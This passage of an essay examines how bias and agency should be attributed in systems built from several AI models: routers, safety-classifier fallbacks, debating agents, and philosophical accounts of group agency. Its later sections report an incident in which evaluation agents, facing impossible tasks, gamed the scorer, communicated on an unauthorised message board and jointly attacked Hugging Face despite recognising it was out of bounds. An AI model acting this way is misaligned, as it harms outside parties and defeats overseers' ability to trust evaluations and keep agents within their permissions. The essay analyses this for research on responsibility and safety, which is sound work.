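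Lee and colleagues tuned the method partly on sentences that they also used for the final test. This would normally inflate the measured effect, so the small effect they found is fairly convincing. It shows that different routing need not mean different treatment. Likewise, the bank's routing would not matter if X and Y made the same decisions. But the result may not hold for every model. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (2026), which is about tasks such as analysing faces, describes gates that come to track gender or age when the groups are unbalanced, and calls this "routing-induced bias".

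For most purposes it makes sense to treat a mixture-of-experts model as one model, because its experts don't produce separate answers to compare and the developer trains and releases them together.

### Routers between models

A router between models sends each whole request to a model that could have answered it alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes one such router, which ChatGPT used from August 2025. One model answered most questions quickly, another reasoned for longer about hard ones, and the router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals including when users switched models and which answers they preferred. If people in one group switched to the reasoning model more often, a router trained this way could learn to treat the groups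 differently, even if nobody intended it.

OpenAI planned from the start to merge these abilities into one model, and has partly done so. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, quotes its statement that GPT-5.1 Auto would continue to route each query, while GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think before responding. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users chose the amount of thinking themselves. GPT-6 Sol handled the four lower settings of "GPT-6", and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, handled the highest. ChatGPT still switched models automatically in some cases, such as when subscribers to the most expensive personal plan used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro and were moved to a GPT-5.6 model.

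Which model a ChatGPT user gets now depends largely on their plan. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, while users on most paid plans get GPT-6 Sol by default. Suppose Luna flattered people in 30 per cent of conversations and Sol in 10 per cent. ChatGPT would then flatter free users three times as often as users on those paid plans, even if neither model responded to whether a user was paying. A claim such as "ChatGPT flatters people" would therefore be more accurate for some customers than for others.

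### Filters and fallback models

Filters can block a request or pass it to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automatic classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. If a classifier flags a risky cybersecurity request, the older, weaker Opus 4.8 may answer instead. A label names the model that wrote the reply, and the conversation stays with Opus 4.8 unless the user switches back. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system that sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

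Suppose an employer asks Claude to compare CVs for a security job, and a classifier flags one that describes attacks the candidate has designed. The switch would then have Opus 4.8 compare the candidates instead of Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 favored whichever CV came first and Opus 5 did not, the order of the CVs would matter more for security jobs than for other jobs, even though nobody designed the system to treat those jobs differently.

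A filter's effects are also easy to mistake for an attitude of the model. Anthropic's API labels both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals as "refusal", though a separate field identifies the classifier. Someone who counted refusals without reading that field might conclude that the model was unwilling to discuss biology, when some of those refusals were classifier blocks.

The effect on measurements can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters had blocked, and 55.56 per cent when the testers counted every blocked question as a failure. The first score describes a system of two models with filters, and the second describes only Fable and its filters. Neither describes Fable's own scientific ability,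 because the filters stopped many of the questions from reaching it.

### Retrieval tools and helpers

A retrieval tool finds documents and adds them to the model's context. If it finds three admiring articles about one candidate and none about another, the model's faithful summary will still favour the first candidate. Retrieval can also affect which model answers, since Anthropic's classifiers check search results and files as well as what the user types.

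In other systems a lead model divides a task among helpers and combines their results. One helper might summarise each CV and another check employment dates before the lead model names a candidate. Unlike the bank's X and Y, these models influence each other's decisions, so multiplying their separate rates would not predict what they do together.

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) had models debate cases from Adult Income, a standard set of census records. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo each had a bias score of 0.115 or lower alone, but together they scored above 0.13. This was one of 12 combinations, and the increase is small enough that chance may have contributed to it. The paper concludes that nobody can predict a group's behaviour from its members' behaviour. The example better supports the narrower claim that averaging the members' scores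 is not enough to predict the group's score. The members' responses to one another's arguments might still predict it.

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports larger effects on three tests of stereotyping. In the worst cases, communication spread bias to over 80 per cent of the models in a group and made stereotypes more than three times as strong. Denser communication and competition generally increased bias. These groups did not necessarily have a lead model with helpers, an arrangement that may be able to limit the spread by controlling what each model sees.

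### Does a component's bias reach the output?

Later components can also correct a bias. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a system by Klisura and colleagues that answers questions about privacy. In that system, giving models specialised roles, such as rewriting dialect in a standard form, could reduce differences in how well it served speakers of different dialects. The model that answers the questions may still handle dialect just as badly, but this affects fewer users.

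To find out whether a component's bias reaches the output, an experimenter can again change one thing at a time, this time by swapping the component for an unbiased one. Suppose a helper rates loan applications and a lead model makes the decisions, with these invented figures:

| | Gap in the helper's ratings | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Usual helper | 10 points | 4 points |
| Neutral helper | 0 points | 1 point |

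Removing the helper's 10-point lean reduces the gap in approvals from 4 points to 1, so the lead model corrects most of the lean. The remaining point has another source. If the gap had stayed at 4, none of the helper's bias would have been reaching the approvals, and retraining the helper would have wasted money. If the gap had fallen from 15 to 1, the lead model would have been amplifying the bias. The experimenter also needs to repeat the test in conditions where the correction might fail, such as when a fallback model takes over from the lead.

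Human vision has a bias that later thinking can correct. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with fins that open outward at its ends looks longer than an equally long line whose fins fold back like arrowheads. It still looks longer after someone has measured both lines. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used cases like this in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) to argue that perception relies on modules, which work fast and use a limited range of information rather than everything the person knows.

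Suppose someone has just measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion. Asked which is longer, she says neither, but asked which *looks* longer, she names the one with the outward fins. Her visual system is biased in both cases, but the bias affects only her second answer. If she hadn't measured the lines, it would probably have affected both. Similarly, checking each pair of CVs in both orders keeps the model's bias toward the first CV out of the system's verdicts. The comparison is limited, because the woman knows that her eyes mislead her, while the CV system needs only a rule that its developer wrote.

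The illusion also suggests why instructions sometimes fail. Telling the lead model to be fair may not correct a biased retrieval tool, just as measuring the lines with a ruler doesn't change how they look. Johnson notes that biases in perception and belief can reinforce each other in loops. An AI system could develop such a loop if it stored its own skewed decisions and later retrieved them as precedents.

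### Are such systems agents at all?

Treating a system of this kind as one agent can lead people to blame a model for a filter's refusals, to retrain a model when the routing is at fault, or to expect a lean to continue after another model has taken over. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, make a more general case against it. They argue that agents built on language models are not "normal agents", because of four features of the models underneath:

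- The model keeps no record of one request when it handles the next.
- Its answers depend partly on chance.
- Small changes in wording can alter them a great deal.
- It deals with the world only through text and similar data.

An agent, they say, has to be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent within and across sessions, and not contradict itself too much. They think these four features undermine all of that, and that adding a memory doesn't fix this, because the memory is only more text for the model to read. If two agents ran on the same model and shared part of their stored memory, it would be unclear whether they were two agents or two views of one.

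This makes it hard to count agents, but it matters less for attributing biases. A system that picks the first CV 65 per cent of the time has a steady bias even though each choice involves chance. A model that remembers nothing between requests may be more predictable than one with memory, since earlier cases cannot influence it. Sensitivity to wording would matter more if it changed the bias, but that has to be measured for each tendency. Perrier and Bennett call the extent of the problem largely an empirical question and want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is.

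A natural reply to the whole argument is that human minds also have parts. The woman looking at the lines has a visual system that conflicts with her considered judgement, and nobody denies that she is one person. So conflicting components alone cannot show that a system isn't an agent. To the related objection that people and companies vary too, Perrier and Bennett answer that a person persists however anyone describes them, and a company persists through stable legal practices, while an agent built on a language model depends on text that anyone can rearrange.

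That answer works better for an agent whose character comes from its prompt than for a bias that comes from its weights. The woman and the loan system also differ in how stable their parts are. Her visual system and judgement developed together and will both be there tomorrow, so what we learn about her today is normally a good guide to how she will see and judge next week. The bank can replace X or Y overnight, and the system's past decisions may then be a poor guide to its next ones.

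## When do many models act as one agent?

The bank's router and models never discuss an application. Other systems give many models a shared problem and let them read each other's messages, divide up the work and revise their conclusions. People then say "the agents" decided something or "the swarm" wanted something. Philosophers have long argued over similar statements about companies, courts and states.

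### What makes a group an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit's influential 2011 book *Group Agency* describes a group agent as a collection organised so that it forms and acts on attitudes of its own. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives three conditions that any agent must meet. It must have states that represent how things are (beliefs), have states that represent how it would like things to be (desires or goals), and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs.

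List thinks agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and he describes group agents as AI systems whose hardware is social.

List argues that we should take group agents literally because social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. In his view, if we need a property to explain how something behaves, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. Dennett's criterion of agency is successful prediction from the intentional stance, whereas List treats such prediction only as evidence that the three conditions hold.

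On List's argument, many groups are not agents. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because calling them one would explain nothing. Striking workers cooperate and may share an intention, but List holds that the agents are still the individual workers. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree. For example, a firm's managers can quarrel about its strategy while the firm continues to pursue profit.

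### Three voters and an inconsistent group

Counting the members' opinions does not always show what a group thinks. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom must decide whether a candidate is suitable for a job. The candidate is suitable only if she has enough experience (p) and holds the right licence (q).

| | p: experienced | q: licensed | p and q: suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | Yes | No | No |
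| Tom | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority judgements contradict each other, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. A panel that adopted all three majority judgements would have to tell the candidate that she met each requirement and then reject her for not meeting both.

Several procedures restore consistency, and each has a cost:

| Procedure | Verdict | Cost |
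|---|---|---|
| Vote on p and q, then work out the rest | Suitable | Overrules the two voters who think her unsuitable |
| Vote only on suitability | Unsuitable | The panel can't say which requirement she failed |
| Vote on p, then on suitability, and let these settle q | Unsuitable | A different order would give a different verdict |
| Accept only what everyone accepts | None | The panel has no opinion on anything |
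| Let Ruth decide | Suitable | The attitudes are Ruth's, not the panel's |

Under the first procedure, the votes on suitability don't determine the verdict on suitability. Suppose Sam and Tom had both thought that the candidate lacked experience and a licence. The votes on suitability would still be one yes and two noes, but the panel would now reject both p and q and call her unsuitable. With three requirements, if each voter thinks she fails a different one, every requirement passes by two votes to one, and the panel finds her suitable although no member does.

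List cites formal results showing that the difficulty also arises with methods other than majority voting. A group's views can depend entirely on its members' views taken together, even when its view on a given proposition is not determined by their views on that proposition alone. This is one reason he denies that group agency reduces to the agency of the members.

The arithmetic is the same if Ruth, Sam and Tom are language models. But a panel of models that applies the first procedure only produces consistent verdicts, which at most meets List's condition about beliefs. It doesn't pursue anything, and a developer wrote the fixed rule that combines the votes. The case for agency would be stronger if the panel noticed the conflict, sent one member to check the licence, and revised its verdict because it was trying to fill the job well.

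### Copies and mixed teams

If one model favors the first CV it is shown, a hundred copies of it will too, because they have the same weights. Their choices are correlated, but that doesn't make them a joint agent, just as a hundred alarm clocks set for seven ring together without coordinating. When each copy would have made the same choice without the others, treating them as one agent adds nothing to the explanation of their choices.

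A group of copies can still be inconsistent. Suppose random sampling gives each copy Ruth's, Sam's or Tom's judgements with equal probability. Three copies will then produce one set of each about 22 per cent of the time (6 cases out of 27), and the dilemma will arise.

Different models are less likely than copies of one model to repeat one another's mistakes, so their agreement is usually better evidence that an answer is right. But whether a group acts as one agent depends more on how it is organised than on how similar its members are. A company, for example, can act as one agent even though its employees differ in many ways. A mixed team of models with shared records, a division of labour and a way of settling conflicts could come much closer to meeting List's conditions for agency than a thousand isolated copies.

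### Do biases grow when models interact?

Copies that do influence one another can develop a bias that tests of a single copy miss. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a population. With all four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter. Any letter would have worked equally well, but populations settled on some letters much more often than others.

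Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no detectable preference on their first move, but one appeared later. In a version with only two letters, M and Q, an agent that had failed to match twice in a row chose M with probability 0.848. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q with probability 0.451. If the agent had treated the letters alike, the two probabilities would have been equal.

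So these agents were unbiased only when they had no history. Each was already disposed to favor M after certain sequences of play, and playing the game produced those sequences. A tester could have found this bias in a single agent by giving it invented histories.

Critics objected that the models might just be replaying accounts of such games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models. It adds that a committed minority of agents could overturn a convention, which should not happen if the population were just replaying training data.

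*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, describes an experiment close to the test with invented histories. The researchers extracted four models' response probabilities for every possible history, then used them to simulate populations. With 11 word pairs, populations of 24 and 1,000 runs each, they found that interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's individual preference, or create one where it had none. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more leaned toward "gay". The four models had nearly the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT and Llama populations converged on "his".

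As GPT populations grew, the share of runs that ended on "African" rather than "White" rose from 0.626 to 1, because early luck matters less in a large population. The simulations closely matched runs with real models, so the population's bias could be calculated from the rules of the game and what single agents would do after each history.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) tested groups of models on investing and judging, which are more substantial decisions than choosing a word. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios, and six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared answers written by those two models. The agents saw each other's choices over seven rounds. At a temperature of 0.1, an initial lean toward American shares, or toward answers from the judges' own model, became a consensus within one or two rounds. At 0.8 and above, the groups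 resisted the initial lean better. Low temperatures also made the decisions worse.

Okawa explains the difference with an equation that physicists developed for magnets. Let *m* be the group's lean between two options, from −1 (everyone chooses B) to 1 (everyone chooses A). Let *h* be each agent's own lean, *J* the pull of the other agents and *T* the temperature. Then:

next *m* = tanh((*J* × *m* + *h*) ÷ *T*)

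The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose *h* is 0.05, *J* is 0.5 and the group starts out evenly divided. At a temperature (*T*) of 1, 52.5 per cent choose A in the first round, and the share levels off at about 55 per cent. At a temperature of 0.25, the share rises from 60 per cent in the first round to 77, 93, 98 and then 99. The turning point is where *J* ÷ *T* equals 1. This holds for very large groups, and in a debate among a few agents the change is more gradual. Okawa also reports that mixing different kinds of agents smooths the transition and makes a biased consensus less likely.

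These experiments give good evidence of biased groups, but not of group agents. The equation describes how agents influence each other without including any group beliefs or goals, and we don't attribute goals to a magnet just because its parts influence each other. *Physics of Agents* (2026) applies similar methods to around 10,000 simulated communities of language-model agents and uses them to predict collective behaviour. Where such a model predicts what a group will do, List's argument gives no reason to call the group an agent, since we can explain its behaviour without doing so. However, *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that models with two-valued opinions can't represent richer patterns of opinion. These models also don't cover groups that make plans.

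### Whose motive was it?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

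Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. According to METR, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers. An attack can't have a motive, so this must be shorthand for a claim about the agents. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that learning how the scorer worked was the agents' most common reason for joining. That is a claim about how many agents had this motive, which is different from saying that the group had it.

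The evidence comes from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI analysts tagged every reason they detected:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
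| Reset the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Help peers or the collective | 21 |

The analysts judged that around 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and roughly 30 mainly by solutions or earlier records. If the tags are right, almost every agent in the sample was interested in the scorer, but not all of them joined mainly for that reason.

The tags may be wrong. METR had no time to check them carefully and says the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The sample is also a poor guide to the agents that started the attack, because it covers a single hour when other agents were already under way.

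Some of the 1,200 agents were not active on the board when the attack took place, so the totals do not show that 500 refused. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. METR found one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Such uniform behaviour is expected from copies that read the same messages, so it is weak evidence of a group decision.

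The way the agents organised themselves is better evidence that they worked as a group. The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a successor, which sent about a tenth of all assignments made while the successor was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this successor. Agents could also veto each other's plans. One asked permission to email a real researcher and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others.

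The agents also shared a false belief that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had reached their answers. This belief guided much of their work for days.

All of this could still be joint action by individuals, as in a strike. One researcher suggested to METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and copies would share that habit. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with an account of how individuals synchronise their intentions, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research. That account fits much of what happened on the board. The coordination was also patchy. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. The successor was not a main organiser of the attack, hoped the attack would serve a different plan of its own, and seemed to lose interest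 when it didn't.

Taking the most common motive as the group's motive also faces the discursive dilemma. Suppose the attack made sense only if it would reveal how the scorer worked and knowing this would help agents pass. Each claim could have majority support even if only a minority of agents believed both. This may be realistic, since METR says that agents often had no clear story about how the attack would help them.

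The reports support the conclusion that most of the sampled joiners appeared to be mainly after information about the scorer, and that the attack grew out of organised projects to deceive it. They don't establish that the 700, or the whole board, had a single motive as a group. Some small teams are better candidates for group agents. In one, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, waited in case anyone vetoed it, and then took over. When the first agent came back, it thanked its teammate and left the new arrangement in place. The team's plan continued while the member in charge of it was absent, and describing the team's aim explains more than listing its members' habits would.

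Two experiments could help separate these possibilities. The first would give a single copy the same impossible task without a message board. If it also attacked outside companies to learn about the scorer, the motive would not depend on the group. If it did so only after reading other agents' messages, the interaction would be part of the cause. The second would replace half of a team with a different model midway through a project. If the newcomers adopted the same aim and kept pursuing it despite obstacles, the team's organisation would be sustaining the aim, and shared weights could not be the whole explanation.

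### Does talk of a group hide who is responsible?

Saying that "the swarm" attacked Hugging Face can make it sound as though nobody in particular did. A company that had set up a test badly might welcome that description.

*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that recognising group agents can help where the responsibility of individuals falls short of the harm done. List would say that a group agent adds a possible bearer of responsibility without removing any. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. In this case, blaming only individuals hid the company's responsibility and let it escape blame.

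People also remain answerable for their own roles. List identifies three roles: carrying out an action knowingly and willingly, authorising it, and designing the organisation or system that performs it. Whoever approved the test at OpenAI had an authorising role, and whoever built the environment in which supposedly isolated agents could communicate had a design role. This does not settle how much blame either deserves, and METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

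Being an agent is also not enough to be responsible. List requires that the agent can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. The agents on the board did make moral judgements. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but METR found that such doubts rarely limited what they did. One noted that the attack was out of bounds but continued because its peers were taking part. Even if the board had met List's conditions, it had no assets, so blaming it alone would have left Hugging Face without compensation.

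List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes uses only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too burdensome, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. This second objection is serious for a company that merely insures somebody else's system, but weaker for a developer that ran the test, supplied the agents and connected them to shared infrastructure, because the developer's own part in the events is already a reason to hold it responsible.
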